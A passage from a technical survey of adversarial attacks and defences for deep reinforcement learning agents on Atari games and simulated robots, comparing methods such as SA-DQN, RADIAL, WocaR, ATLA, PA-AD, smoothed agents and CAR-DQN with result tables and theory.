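Liang and colleagues compared the methods under ten-step PGD, MinBest and PA-AD. MinBest here is the single-step attack by Huang and colleagues. PA-AD, by Sun and colleagues, trains a second agent to decide how to change the victim's policy. All the agents had trained at 1/255, and the table gives their rewards at 3/255.

| Game | Agent | Natural | PGD | MinBest | PA-AD |
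|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | SA-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 20.6 | 18.7 |
| Pong | RADIAL-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 19.5 | 13.2 |
| Pong | WocaR-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 20.8 | 19.7 |
| Freeway | SA-DQN | 30.0 | 30.0 | 18.3 | 9.5 |
| Freeway | RADIAL-DQN | 33.1 | 33.2 | 16.4 | 10.8 |
| Freeway | WocaR-DQN | 31.2 | 31.4 | 19.8 | 12.3 |
| BankHeist | SA-DQN | 1,245 | 1,176 | 1,024 | 489 |
| BankHeist | RADIAL-DQN | 1,178 | 1,176 | 928 | 508 |
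| BankHeist | WocaR-DQN | 1,220 | 1,214 | 1,045 | 754 |
| RoadRunner | SA-DQN | 44,638 | 20,678 | 4,214 | 5,516 |
| RoadRunner | RADIAL-DQN | 44,675 | 38,576 | 8,476 | 1,290 |
| RoadRunner | WocaR-DQN | 44,156 | 38,720 | 10,545 | 8,239 |

In RoadRunner, RADIAL's reward of 38,576 under PGD is nearly level with WocaR's. Under PA-AD, WocaR earns 8,239, more than six times RADIAL's 1,290 but less than a fifth of its own natural reward. RADIAL does better than SA-DQN under PGD but worse under PA-AD, so their ranking depends on the attack.

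MinBest damages the robust agents more in one step than PGD does in ten. This may be because PGD's small steps can leave pixels short of the edge of the budget, whereas MinBest's single step moves every pixel to the edge.

RADIAL's natural reward in BankHeist is 1,178 in this table and 1,349.5 in its original paper. Liang and colleagues trained every agent for 6 million frames, so their RADIAL agent did not get the extra 4.5 million steps. The lower reward is consistent with the suspicion that RADIAL's apparent gain over vanilla DQN came from longer training, though other settings may also have differed. SA-DQN and RADIAL also have the same mean and standard deviation under PGD in BankHeist (1,176 ± 63), which may be a copying error.

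WocaR's natural rewards were 8% below those of vanilla DQN in Freeway, 7% below in BankHeist and 3% below in RoadRunner. Training took about 35 hours for SA-DQN, 17 for RADIAL and 18 for WocaR. Li and colleagues later measured about 27, 12 and 20 hours in their set-up, where WocaR took about two-thirds longer to train than RADIAL.

### Results on simulated robots

For the robots, Liang and colleagues added PA-ATLA, which alternately trains the agent and a learned attacker. They trained 30 agents per method and reported one with medium performance, because results varied so much between runs. For each type of learned attack, they trained 100 attackers and reported the lowest reward. Each pair below gives the natural reward, followed by the lowest reward across five types of attack.

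| Robot and budget | PPO | SA-PPO | RADIAL-PPO | PA-ATLA-PPO | WocaR-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | 7,117 / −660 | 3,632 / 2,512 | 4,724 / 2,674 | 6,289 / 3,840 | 6,032 / 4,269 |
| Hopper, 0.075 | 3,167 / 160 | 3,705 / 856 | 3,740 / 1,439 | 3,449 / 1,529 | 3,616 / 2,390 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | 4,472 / 804 | 4,487 / 1,042 | 5,251 / 1,395 | 4,178 / 2,248 | 4,156 / 2,722 |
| Ant, 0.15 | 5,687 / −2,580 | 4,292 / −1,296 | 5,076 / 1,544 | 5,469 / 2,986 | 5,596 / 3,164 |

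WocaR had the highest worst-case reward on all four robots. Compared with plain PPO, its natural reward was 15% lower on HalfCheetah, 7% lower on Walker2d, 2% lower on Ant and 14% higher on Hopper. RADIAL had the highest natural reward on Hopper and Walker2d, but on Walker2d it lost almost three quarters of that reward under the strongest attack.

Of the two Walker2d agents that did best under attack, the PA-ATLA agent hopped on one leg and the WocaR agent lowered its body. Liang and colleagues took the hopping as a possible sign that the PA-ATLA agent had adapted to the particular attacker it trained against.

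WocaR also took the least time to train on Hopper, finishing 2 million steps in 2.3 hours. SA-PPO took 3.0 hours for the same number of steps, RADIAL took 3.2 hours for 4 million, and PA-ATLA took 5.2 hours for 5 million. RADIAL's natural reward on Walker2d depended heavily on the length of training, falling from 5,251 to 2,143 when Liang and colleagues limited every method to 2 million steps.

To study the trade-off between robustness and natural reward, they trained agents on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah with 40 values of the weight κ_wst between 0 and 1. As the weight rose, worst-case reward went up and natural reward went down. Agents trained with a weight near 0 behaved like ordinary PPO agents, scoring well without an attack and very badly with one.

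### How much the smoothness penalty contributes

WocaR combines the worst-attack critic with a smoothness penalty, so the full method's results do not show how much each part contributes. When Liang and colleagues removed the penalty, robustness dropped but stayed above that of the methods that train against a learned attacker. They concluded that the critic was decisive.

Andam and colleagues got a different result in 2026. They trained PPO agents with and without the penalty and tested each reported agent against 2,328 learned attackers. Each pair gives the natural reward, then the lowest reward across three families of attack.

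| Robot | WocaR without penalty | WocaR with penalty | RADIAL without penalty | RADIAL with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,666 / −89 | 4,786 / 4,397 | 4,054 / 4,028 | 5,272 / 4,614 |
| Hopper | 3,317 / 596 | 3,147 / 1,151 | 3,487 / 859 | 2,877 / 1,054 |
| Walker2d | 6,403 / 185 | 4,800 / 4,444 | 3,114 / 543 | 4,588 / 3,977 |

Without the penalty, WocaR lost nearly all its reward on HalfCheetah and Walker2d. With it, the agents kept over 90% of their natural reward under attack on both robots, but that natural reward was 16% and 25% lower. The penalty improved both RADIAL's natural reward and its performance under attack on the same robots. These rewards are not directly comparable with those in Liang and colleagues' table, because Andam and colleagues used a different network and reported the agents that did best under attack.

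Their theory offers an explanation. They proved a limit on how much reward an agent can lose to an attack, and it has two terms. WocaR's worst-case loss reduces the first, and the second grows with the shift in the agent's action probabilities. Minimising the worst-case loss alone does not control this shift. If small perturbations can change the action a lot, the set A_adv is large, and the critic can only assign low values to most routes.

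## 2020 to 2024: attackers stronger than PGD

The untargeted PGD attack behind most Atari results is designed only to change the agent's preferred action, regardless of the effect on episode reward. Between 2020 and 2024, researchers built attacks to reduce the reward itself and tested them on agents that had performed well under PGD.

### Scores that rise under attack

An attack that only changes an agent's actions can improve its play, as it did in Freeway. Oikarinen and colleagues saw the same in the ProcGen games CoinRun and Jumper. Under PGD at 5/255, their RADIAL-PPO agent's score rose from 7.12 to 7.34 on the CoinRun training levels and from 6.59 to 6.83 in Jumper. They took the increases as a sign that untargeted PGD is a weak attack. The scores alone are weak evidence for this, because each average has a standard error of about 0.15 and differences of 0.2 could be chance.

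The robot tests that Zhang and colleagues published in 2021 include clearer cases. On Ant, their SA-PPO agent (PPO with the smoothness penalty) earned more under random noise (4,986) than without an attack (4,292). The standard deviations were about 400 over 50 episodes, so the gap of almost 700 is not chance. An undefended PPO agent earned 5,687 on the same robot, so the SA-PPO agent had room to improve.

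PGD can also make an undefended agent look robust. Oikarinen and colleagues trained an ordinary A3C agent for BankHeist that scored 1,109 without an attack and 1,102 under PGD at 1/255. They suggested that its pooling layers absorb small changes and that its more random training prepared it for occasional wrong actions. Sun and colleagues later attacked an undefended BankHeist agent trained with A2C, a similar algorithm. It scored 1,228 without an attack, 972 under MinBest, and 436 under an attacker that plans ahead, all at 1/255. The two agents had different networks, but the second result shows that attacks on single actions can greatly underestimate an agent's vulnerability.

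### Maximal action difference

Early attacks on robots relied on the agent's critic. PPO's critic estimates only the value V(s) of a state, not the value of an action, so in 2020 Zhang and colleagues adapted the critic attack to look for the observation with the lowest V. But an observation can have a low V even when the agent's response to it is harmless, which is the same flaw they had found in the formula by Pattanaik and colleagues.

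They proposed two attacks that do not use the agent's own critic. The simpler one, maximal action difference (MAD), works like this:

1. Compute the agent's action distribution in the true state s.
2. Start from s and take a small gradient step that increases the KL divergence between this distribution and the one for the changed observation. Add random noise, as SGLD does, to get away from s.
3. Clip the observation to the budget and repeat.

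The SA-PPO penalty reduces the same divergence during training that MAD maximizes, so MAD is a lenient test of SA-PPO agents. MAD also does not account for reward. A large change in a joint's torque may have little effect on reward, while a small change at the wrong moment may make the robot fall.

### Robust Sarsa

The second attack, Robust Sarsa, has two stages and estimates how much reward the agent will lose by taking an action. Sarsa is an older algorithm that learns the Q-values of a fixed policy from sequences of state, action, reward, next state and next action.

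First, the attacker runs the frozen agent, records its moves, and trains a new Q-network on them with the loss

[ r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]² + λ · max over â near a of [ Q(s, â) − Q(s, a) ]²

The first term makes the Q-values consistent with the rewards the agent collects. The second penalises the Q-network if its output changes sharply when the action changes slightly, because the slopes of such a network don't reliably show which actions are bad. A convex relaxation gives an upper bound on the maximum, so the attacker benefits here from a technique used for certified bounds.

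In the second stage, the attacker searches within the budget for an observation s̃ that minimises Q(s, π(s̃)), where π(s̃) is the action the agent takes when it sees s̃. The Q-network evaluates this action in the true state s.

The second term often makes the attack much stronger. Adding it cut an undefended Hopper agent's reward under attack from 2,757 to 779, and that of an undefended agent on Walker2d, a two-legged robot, from 2,225 to 914. On Humanoid, however, the attack was stronger without the term, leaving the undefended agent with 716 rather than 1,036.

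### SA-PPO under five attacks

The table gives average rewards over 50 episodes. The last column is the lowest result among random noise, the critic attack, MAD, Robust Sarsa, and MAD combined with Robust Sarsa. "SGLD" agents used the noisy gradient search to solve the inner maximisation in training, and "convex" agents used a convex relaxation.

| Robot and budget | Agent | Natural | Critic attack | MAD | Robust Sarsa | Lowest of five |
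|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 0.075 | PPO | 3,168 | 1,799 | 1,505 | 779 | 734 |
| Hopper, 0.075 | SA-PPO (SGLD) | 3,523 | 3,666 | 2,997 | 1,403 | 1,403 |
| Hopper, 0.075 | SA-PPO (convex) | 3,704 | 3,698 | 3,443 | 1,236 | 1,224 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | PPO | 4,620 | 4,589 | 4,469 | 914 | 914 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | SA-PPO (SGLD) | 4,912 | 5,019 | 4,756 | 2,606 | 2,468 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | SA-PPO (convex) | 4,487 | 4,572 | 4,343 | 2,168 | 2,076 |
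| Humanoid, 0.075 | PPO | 5,271 | 5,495 | 1,140 | 1,036 | 884 |
| Humanoid, 0.075 | SA-PPO (SGLD) | 6,624 | 6,587 | 6,586 | 6,201 | 6,074 |
| Humanoid, 0.075 | SA-PPO (convex) | 6,401 | 6,398 | 6,380 | 4,707 | 4,690 |

The undefended PPO agent on Walker2d lost almost no reward under the critic attack or MAD, but it lost four fifths of its reward under Robust Sarsa. Testing with only the first two attacks would have made the agent look robust.

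SA-PPO kept far more reward than PPO under the strongest attack on every robot, though it still lost more than half of its reward on Hopper. The SGLD agents did better than the convex ones under this attack on all three robots, whereas convex training was clearly better on Atari. The difference between the solvers is uncertain because each row reports a single agent and PPO results vary a great deal between training runs. The evidence for SA-PPO's advantage over PPO is stronger, because Zhang and colleagues trained at least 15 agents of each kind and most SA-PPO agents kept more reward under the strongest attack.

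On Humanoid, the penalty also raised natural reward, from 5,271 to 6,624 with SGLD and 6,401 with the convex relaxation. Zhang and colleagues found this gain consistently across training runs. They suggested that a robust objective can help in hard-to-learn environments with many inputs. Some of the gain may come from tuning, because they tried six weights for the penalty but took PPO's settings from earlier work.

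The same experiments included PPO agents trained on observations perturbed by the critic attack. When the attack covered half of the training steps, natural reward fell to 174 on Hopper, 234 on Humanoid and −11 on Walker2d. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a general difficulty with such training. Perturbations add up over an episode, so strong attacks can make the task unsolvable and leave the agent nothing to learn from, while weak ones produce little robustness. Results also depend on the implementation. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the method in 2021, the Hopper agent had a natural reward of 2,755, but its lowest reward under attack was 291, less than the 636 of an undefended agent.

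### SA-RL: training the attacker

MAD and Robust Sarsa still choose each perturbation separately, so they can miss a worse outcome later in the episode, as the greedy worst-case reward can. Sun and colleagues used small example environments to prove that four kinds of attack can miss the strongest adversary: lowering the probability of the best action, raising the probability of the worst action, minimising the Q-value, and maximising the change in the policy.

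Zhang and colleagues had shown in 2020 that attacking a fixed agent is an ordinary Markov decision process. In 2021 they used reinforcement learning to solve it:

1. The attacker's network receives the true state and outputs a change for every input value.
2. The program clips the changed observation to the budget and shows it to the agent.
3. The agent acts, and the attacker receives the negative of the agent's reward.
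4. After each batch of steps, PPO updates the attacker's network, while the agent's weights stay frozen.

Sun and colleagues call this attack SA-RL, a name some papers also use for the defences SA-DQN and SA-PPO. The attacker treats the agent as part of the environment, so it needs no access to the agent's weights or gradients.

On HalfCheetah, a running robot, an undefended PPO agent earned a reward of 7,117 without an attack, 489 under Robust Sarsa and −660 under the learned attacker. On Ant, the rewards were 5,687, 268 and −872. Robust Sarsa stopped the robots, whereas the learned attacker made them run backwards, which earns a negative reward.

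The strength of a learned attacker depends on how it is trained. Sun and colleagues trained SA-RL attackers with 216 combinations of settings against an undefended Walker2d agent with a natural reward of 4,472. Most left the agent with a reward between 4,000 and 4,500, and only one brought it below 2,000. Someone who tried only a few combinations would probably have concluded that the agent was robust. This is why Andam and colleagues trained thousands of attackers per agent in 2026.

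Results for older attacks vary in the same way. The SA-PPO agent for Walker2d has a natural reward of 4,487 in both the 2020 and the 2021 papers, so it is probably the same agent. Robust Sarsa cut its reward to 2,168 in the 2020 paper but only to 3,808 in the 2021 paper. The learned attacker of 2021 cut it to 2,908, so although that attack is stronger on average, it did less damage here than a well-tuned run of Robust Sarsa.

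### ATLA: training against a learned attacker

An agent can train against a learned attacker, which may find weaknesses that gradient attacks miss. In alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), Zhang and colleagues update the agent and the attacker in alternate rounds, keeping one fixed while the other trains. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) presents ATLA as a response to earlier defences that were not robust enough against stronger attacks.

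They also gave some agents an LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that carries information from earlier steps, because memory helps when single observations are unreliable. A third version added the smoothness penalty. They trained 21 agents per method and reported the one with median robustness. In each pair, the first number is the natural reward and the second is the lowest reward across six types of attack, which together included hundreds of trained attackers.

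| Robot | PPO | SA-PPO | ATLA | ATLA with LSTM | ATLA with LSTM and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 / 636 | 3,705 / 1,076 | 2,559 / 976 | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,291 / 1,772 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 / 1,086 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 3,842 / 3,239 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 / −660 | 3,632 / 3,028 | 5,417 / 2,170 | 5,766 / 2,485 | 6,157 / 4,806 |
| Ant | 5,687 / −872 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 4,894 / 33 | 5,612 / 716 | 5,359 / 3,765 |

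In the paper's table, plain ATLA had a lower worst-case reward than SA-PPO on all four robots, although the text describes it as better on Hopper and Walker2d. The penalty made the largest difference on Ant, where it raised the worst-case reward from 716 to 3,765. Memory alone did not help. A PPO agent with an LSTM, trained without an attacker, had worst-case rewards of −513 on Ant and −886 on HalfCheetah.

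On Hopper, the penalty alone did not match the ATLA agents either, even as Zhang and colleagues raised its weight step by step. At the largest weight, natural reward fell to 1,436. On HalfCheetah, SA-PPO had about half the natural reward of PPO, while the full ATLA agent was only 13% below PPO and also much more robust. Robustness on this robot therefore did not require the large loss of natural reward seen with SA-PPO.

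### PA-AD: a director and an actor

SA-RL has to choose a value for every input, which is manageable for a robot with 11 inputs but not for an Atari agent with tens of thousands. Sun and colleagues trained SA-RL for 5 million frames to attack undefended DQN agents, and it barely affected several of them. In Freeway, the agent kept all 34 points.

Their own attack, PA-AD (policy adversarial actor director), uses the fact that a perturbed image harms an agent only through the action it triggers. Choosing among at most 18 actions is a much smaller problem than choosing thousands of pixel values. Against an agent that always takes its preferred action, each step works as follows:

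1. The director, a network trained by reinforcement learning, sees the true state and picks the action it wants the agent to take.
2. The actor, a gradient search with no training of its own, looks for an image within the budget that makes the agent prefer that action.
3. The agent sees the image and acts. If the actor's search failed, the agent may still take a different action.
4. The director receives the negative of the agent's reward and learns from it which requests pay off.

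If the agent samples its actions from a distribution, the director picks a direction in which to shift the probabilities, and the actor shifts them that way as far as the budget allows. For robots, the director picks a target action and the actor brings the agent's action as close to it as possible.

Sun and colleagues proved that PA-AD gives an optimal adversary if its director is optimal and its actor solves its problem exactly. In practice the actor uses FGSM or PGD, so it can miss perturbations, as those methods do. Unlike SA-RL, PA-AD needs the agent's weights.

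The attack worked against undefended DQN agents at very small budgets. In Pong, with a budget of 0.0002 (one twentieth of a grey level), it reduced the score from 21 to −21, while MinBest reduced it to −10. In RoadRunner, with a budget of 0.0005, it reduced the score from 46,278 to 0, while MinBest reduced it to 17,012. Rounding to whole grey levels would remove changes this small, as it would for the 2017 attacks by Huang and colleagues.

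On robot tasks, PA-AD defeated defences that had withstood the attacks of 2021. The table compares each agent's reward under the strongest earlier attack with its reward under PA-AD. "ATLA" refers to the version with memory and the penalty.

| Robot | SA-PPO, earlier worst case | SA-PPO, PA-AD | ATLA, earlier worst case | ATLA, PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,076 | 856 | 1,772 | 1,232 |
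| Walker2d | 2,908 | 1,042 | 3,239 | 1,224 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,028 | 2,512 | 4,806 | 2,576 |
| Ant | 2,511 | −1,296 | 3,765 | 220 |

Sun and colleagues then trained PA-ATLA agents, alternating between training the agent and training a PA-AD attacker. Under PA-AD attack, these agents did far better than ATLA agents, scoring 2,986 against 220 on Ant. Under SA-RL attack, the ATLA agents did slightly better on all four robots. Agents therefore adapt partly to the attacker they train with, so testing them against that attacker overstates their robustness.

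PA-AD is not always the strongest attack. SA-RL reduced the undefended HalfCheetah agent's reward to −660, while PA-AD reduced it only to −356. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* lists a 2024 attack that links the perturbations at successive steps and lowers the rewards of robust agents further.

### RADIAL-DQN at three grey levels

Under ten-step PGD at 3/255, three times its training budget, RADIAL-DQN had kept 39,560 in RoadRunner and 1,348 in BankHeist. Sun and colleagues attacked RADIAL-DQN agents that the RADIAL team had released, using 30 gradient steps for every attack that needs a search. The results at 3/255 were:

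| Attack | RoadRunner | BankHeist |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39,102 | 1,060 |
| Random noise | 23,766 | 1,011 |
| MinBest | 9,808 | 801 |
| MinBest with momentum | 35,598 | 460 |
| MinQ (aims at the lowest Q-value) | 39,866 | 842 |
| MaxDiff (the MAD objective) | 18,994 | 1,023 |
| PA-AD | 1,366 | 397 |

Under attack, the agents scored 97% below the published reward in RoadRunner and 71% below it in BankHeist. Part of the gap arises because these agents had lower natural rewards than the ones in the final RADIAL paper (39,102 against 44,495 in RoadRunner, and 1,060 against 1,349.5 in BankHeist), so Sun and colleagues probably had an earlier release. Measured against their own natural rewards, the agents lost 97% and 63%. The RADIAL agents that Liang and colleagues tested lost a similar share of their reward under PA-AD.

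The other rows show that the result of any one simple attack is a poor guide to the worst case. MinQ had no effect in RoadRunner, and momentum made MinBest much weaker there but much stronger in BankHeist. Even random noise, which changes every pixel by the full three grey levels, did more damage in RoadRunner than two of the gradient attacks.

RADIAL's A3C agents were more robust than its DQN agents. At 3/255 in RoadRunner, PA-AD lowered their reward only from 30,854 to 29,768. In BankHeist, the reward fell from 847 to 620. However, the A3C agents had lower natural rewards, so the better choice depends on how likely a strong attack is.

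### Brightness, rotation and blur

All these attackers keep within an ℓ∞ budget and compute their perturbations for a particular agent. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) drops both conditions. It uses ordinary image changes that require no access to the agent: brightness and contrast, blur, compression artefacts, small rotations, shifts of one or two pixels, and slight changes of perspective. Korkmaz measured their visibility with LPIPS, a metric that compares images by the internal activations of a trained vision network and tracks human judgement fairly well.

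These changes were as harmful as computed attacks. In BankHeist, a rotation of 1.4 degrees cut an ordinary agent's score to 2, while a Carlini and Wagner attack cut it to 15. The rotation was also less visible, as measured by LPIPS.

Korkmaz then applied the changes to SA-DQN and RADIAL agents in BankHeist and Pong and reported the impact, which is 0 if the score does not change and 1 if it drops to the minimum. At the settings that broke ordinary agents, almost every change also had an impact near 1 on the robust agents. The main exception was blur in BankHeist, which had an impact of 0.003 on SA-DQN but 0.985 on RADIAL and 0.983 on the ordinary agent.

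The stronger claim, that robust training makes agents more fragile, is based on experiments that varied the size of each change. Brightness shifts between 3.1 and 20 made the robust agents collapse but barely affected the ordinary one. Korkmaz suggests that robust training protects against fine-grained perturbations, such as those from gradient attacks, but leaves the network weaker against broad changes like brightness.

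This result doesn't contradict the certificates, because the brightness scale appears to run from 0 to 255, which would make even a shift of 3.1 about three times the largest change the agents trained on. Oikarinen and colleagues had warned that their method covers only norm-bounded perturbations. But the result is a reason not to treat "robust" as a general property, since a person would hardly notice some of these changes.

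### Smoothed agents and the attack that missed them

Randomised smoothing is a defence in which the agent makes many copies of its observation, adds random Gaussian noise to each, and combines the network's outputs. A small perturbation then has little effect on the combined output, and a theorem bounds that effect. *CROP* applied smoothing to trained DQN agents at test time.

Sun, Gao and Weng (2024) found in *Breaking the Barrier* that adding smoothing badly hurt ordinary play in agents whose networks had never trained on noisy images. With results averaged over Pong, Freeway and RoadRunner, and scaled so that an undefended DQN scores 1 without an attack, a RADIAL agent dropped from 0.93 to 0.31 and an SA-DQN agent from 0.95 to 0.35.

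They therefore trained a denoiser, a network that cleans up the noisy image before it reaches the Q-network. Their agent, S-DQN, lets each noisy copy vote for an action and takes the winner. If p₁ and p₂ are the vote shares of the top two actions, σ is the size of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, the action cannot change under any perturbation whose ℓ2 length is below

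R = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) ]

With σ = 0.1 and shares of 90% and 10%, R is about 0.13. A change of one grey level in every pixel of an 84 by 84 frame has an ℓ2 norm of about 0.33, so this guarantee would not cover the usual Atari budget.

*CROP* averages the Q-values instead of counting votes, and its guaranteed radius depends on the range that the Q-values can take. Sun, Gao and Weng show that for Q-values of 3 and −3 and the same noise, the radius is 0.007 if the range is −10 to 10 and 0.086 if it is −3.5 to 3.5. *CROP* estimated the range from sampled games, so if the true range is wider, the reported radius is too large.

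The measured robustness of smoothed agents could also be too high. Ordinary PGD computes its gradient on the image without noise, but a smoothed agent never acts on that image. The replacement test, Smoothed Attack, works as follows:

1. Find the action that wins the vote.
2. Add noise of the same size as the agent's to the image.
3. Search for a perturbation that lowers the probability of the winning action on the noisy image, following the gradient through the denoiser and the Q-network.

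At a budget of 0.05, almost 13 grey levels, the S-DQN agents earned:

| Game | No attack | Ordinary PGD | Smoothed PGD | Ordinary PA-AD | Smoothed PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.4 | 19.4 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 18.6 |
| Freeway | 34.0 | 32.0 | 6.6 | 19.8 | 13.0 |
| RoadRunner | 47,480 | 17,740 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Freeway agent looked almost unharmed under ordinary PGD. Ordinary PA-AD had already exposed much of the weakness, and smoothed PGD did more damage in Freeway than either version of PA-AD. For smoothed PPO agents, Sun, Gao and Weng found no significant difference between ordinary and smoothed attacks.

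### Which published claims held up

The certified Atari results held up under PA-AD. At 1/255, PA-AD noticeably lowered SA-DQN's reward only in RoadRunner, where the bounds covered fewer than half of the steps and the drop was 17%. RADIAL's claims at 1/255 also held up fairly well, since PA-AD lowered the released agents' rewards by 2% in RoadRunner and 6% in BankHeist.

Claims that Atari agents were robust to attacks beyond their training budget did not hold. The clearest failure is RADIAL in RoadRunner at 3/255, and results at larger budgets depend on who runs the test. Sun, Gao and Weng ran PGD on three defended agents without smoothing, and their stronger smoothed version of PGD on an S-DQN agent built on RADIAL. The scores use the same scale, on which an undefended DQN scores 1 without an attack.

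| Agent | No attack | 0.01 (2.6 grey levels) | 0.02 (5.1) | 0.03 (7.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-DQN | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| RADIAL-DQN | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| WocaR-DQN | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| S-DQN on RADIAL | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.83 |

WocaR, which led in the tests in its own paper at 3/255, is last here at 0.01 and 0.02. The smoothed agent kept most of its reward at budgets where the others collapsed, and its natural reward was no lower than that of RADIAL alone.

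Under stronger attacks, the reported rankings of methods on robot tasks often held, but the reward levels did not. Oikarinen and colleagues tested RADIAL-PPO only with MAD, and the Hopper agent kept 87% of its natural reward at a budget of 0.075. When Liang and colleagues used learned attackers, RADIAL-PPO kept 38%, but still beat SA-PPO on all four robots. SA-PPO kept more than two thirds of its reward on HalfCheetah under every attack, but failed completely on Ant.

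The rankings also changed when Sun, Gao and Weng retrained these methods on Hopper and Walker2d, with 15 agents each. SA-PPO had a higher worst-case reward than ATLA and PA-ATLA (0.27 against 0.18 and 0.21 on a normalised scale), the reverse of the 2021 results. SA-PPO's best result, the 6,074 that it kept on Humanoid, has not been tested as thoroughly, because neither the SA-RL nor the PA-AD experiments included Humanoid.

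## 2024 to early 2025: CAR-DQN and the argument that robustness need not cost reward

By 2024, most defences treated natural and robust reward as competing goals and used a weight such as κ to balance them. Zhang and colleagues had given a theoretical reason for this in 2020 by proving that some environments have no optimal robust policy. At ICML 2024, Li and colleagues argued that such environments are unusual. They proved that if no allowed perturbation changes which action is truly best, the ordinary optimal policy is also the optimal robust policy, so a robust agent need not give up any reward. They then asked why training towards that policy still produces fragile agents, and used their answer to design a training method, CAR-DQN (consistent adversarial robust deep Q-network).

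### The consistency assumption

Let Q* stand for the Q-values of the best possible policy, and B(s) for the observations that an attacker may show when the true state is s. Li and colleagues define a smaller set, containing only the observations that call for the same action as s:

B*(s) = { s̃ in B(s) : argmaxₐ Q*(s̃, a) = argmaxₐ Q*(s, a) }

Here argmax gives every action with the highest value. The consistency assumption is that B*(s) = B(s) for every state. In Pong, this means an attacker can alter a frame but cannot turn one where the best action is "up" into one where it is "down". The three-state example from 2020 breaks the assumption because its adversary can swap states that need different actions.

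The main result is that the ordinary optimal policy is also optimal under attack. An agent following it sees s̃ and takes the best action there, which by assumption is also best in s. It therefore earns the highest possible value from every state, whatever the attacker does. Any other policy, once attacked, behaves like some ordinary policy in the true environment, and no ordinary policy can earn more.

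The assumption is about the environment, not the trained network. Li and colleagues illustrate it with pairs of frames from Pong, Freeway and RoadRunner in which the attack did not change the best move. A network that changes its move in such a case has made an avoidable mistake.

They also define an update for Q-values under attack:

(T_car Q)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ min over s̃′ in B(s′) of Q(s′, a′) ], where a′ is the action that Q ranks highest at s̃′

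In Li and colleagues' update, the agent chooses its action from the false observation s̃′, but the value of that action depends on the true next state s′. Under the consistency assumption, the update leaves Q* unchanged. Repeated ordinary Bellman updates always converge because each one brings any two sets of Q-values closer together, but Li and colleagues found an example in which their update moves them further apart. They could therefore prove only that repeated updates end near Q* when rewards and transitions change smoothly with the state. The remaining error is at most 2γεL/(1 − γ), or 198εL at γ = 0.99, where L measures how fast the updated values change with the state. CAR-DQN doesn't use this update in training.

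*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, the group's February 2025 extension, replaces the assumption with a model called the intrinsic state-adversarial Markov decision process (ISA-MDP). In this model the attacker may show only observations in B*(s). The ordinary optimal policy is then optimal under attack in every environment, because the definition excludes any observation that would lead it to a wrong action. A real attacker can show any observation in B(s), so the model is useful only if the two sets rarely differ. Li and colleagues argue that the difference is negligible in complex environments.

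### How many states are exceptions

A state is exceptional if some allowed observation has a different best action. Li and colleagues proved that every exceptional state lies within the budget of a point where the best actions tie or where Q* jumps and the best action changes. Between a state where "up" is best and one where "down" is best, the two Q-values must either cross, which produces a tie, or jump past each other.

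From this they conclude that the exceptions fill about ε^d of the state space, where d is the number of input values. Their agents see one frame of 84 by 84 pixels, so d is 7,056. With ε = 1/255, this share is below 10^−16,980.

They proved this rate only for a continuous Q* with finitely many tied states, a very restrictive condition. Suppose the state is a point in a square, with "left" the best action on one side and "right" on the other. If Q* is continuous, the tied states form a line between the two regions, because finitely many points cannot separate them. If the square has side 1, the line is straight and vertical, and the budget is 0.01, the exceptions form a strip 0.02 wide, or 2% of the area. The share is still 2% in a unit cube of any higher dimension with the same kind of dividing surface.

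The share can also be much larger. Suppose the best action depends on whether the average brightness of an 84 by 84 frame is above one half. If every pixel is random, the average has a standard deviation of about 0.0034. An attacker who may change each pixel by one grey level can move the average by 0.0039, so about three quarters of these frames are exceptional. No Atari game works like this, but the example shows that a small budget in a space with many dimensions doesn't guarantee few exceptions.

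The volume of exceptions in pixel space is also a poor guide to how often an agent meets them. A game can produce only a finite number of frames, and a finite set has no volume, so all or none of those frames could be exceptions without changing that volume. The assumption is still plausible for these games, because real frames that need different actions usually differ visibly. If any pixel differs by more than two grey levels, an attacker who can change each pixel by at most one level cannot make the two frames look the same.

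A single frame also leaves out part of the game's state, such as which way the ball is moving in Pong, so the best action can differ between two identical frames even without an attacker. The theory assumes that an agent sees the full state when there is no attacker. The missing information does little harm in Pong, since agents still win every point.

In robot control, an agent may spend much of its time in the exceptional states, where a small change in the state changes the best action. When an agent balances a pole on a cart, for example, the best direction to push the cart changes as the pole passes the vertical, and a good agent keeps the pole near the vertical. The exceptional states could fill 2% of the state space and still make up most of an episode.

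But mistakes near a tie often lose little reward. If Q* changes by at most L per unit of distance, the best action at s̃ is at most 2Lε worse than the best action in the true state. An agent that always takes the best action for what it sees therefore loses at most 2Lε/(1 − γ) in total, which is 200Lε at γ = 0.99. So even where the assumption fails, the loss may be small if Q* is smooth. It can be large where Q* jumps, for example where one step decides whether a car hits the chicken in Freeway.

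### Small average errors and small maximum errors

If the ordinary optimal policy is robust, an agent that aims for it should be robust too. Li and colleagues attribute the fragility of ordinary agents to how training measures error. DQN learns Q-values by reducing the average error over the moves in its memory, and that average can be low even when the error is large in a few places.

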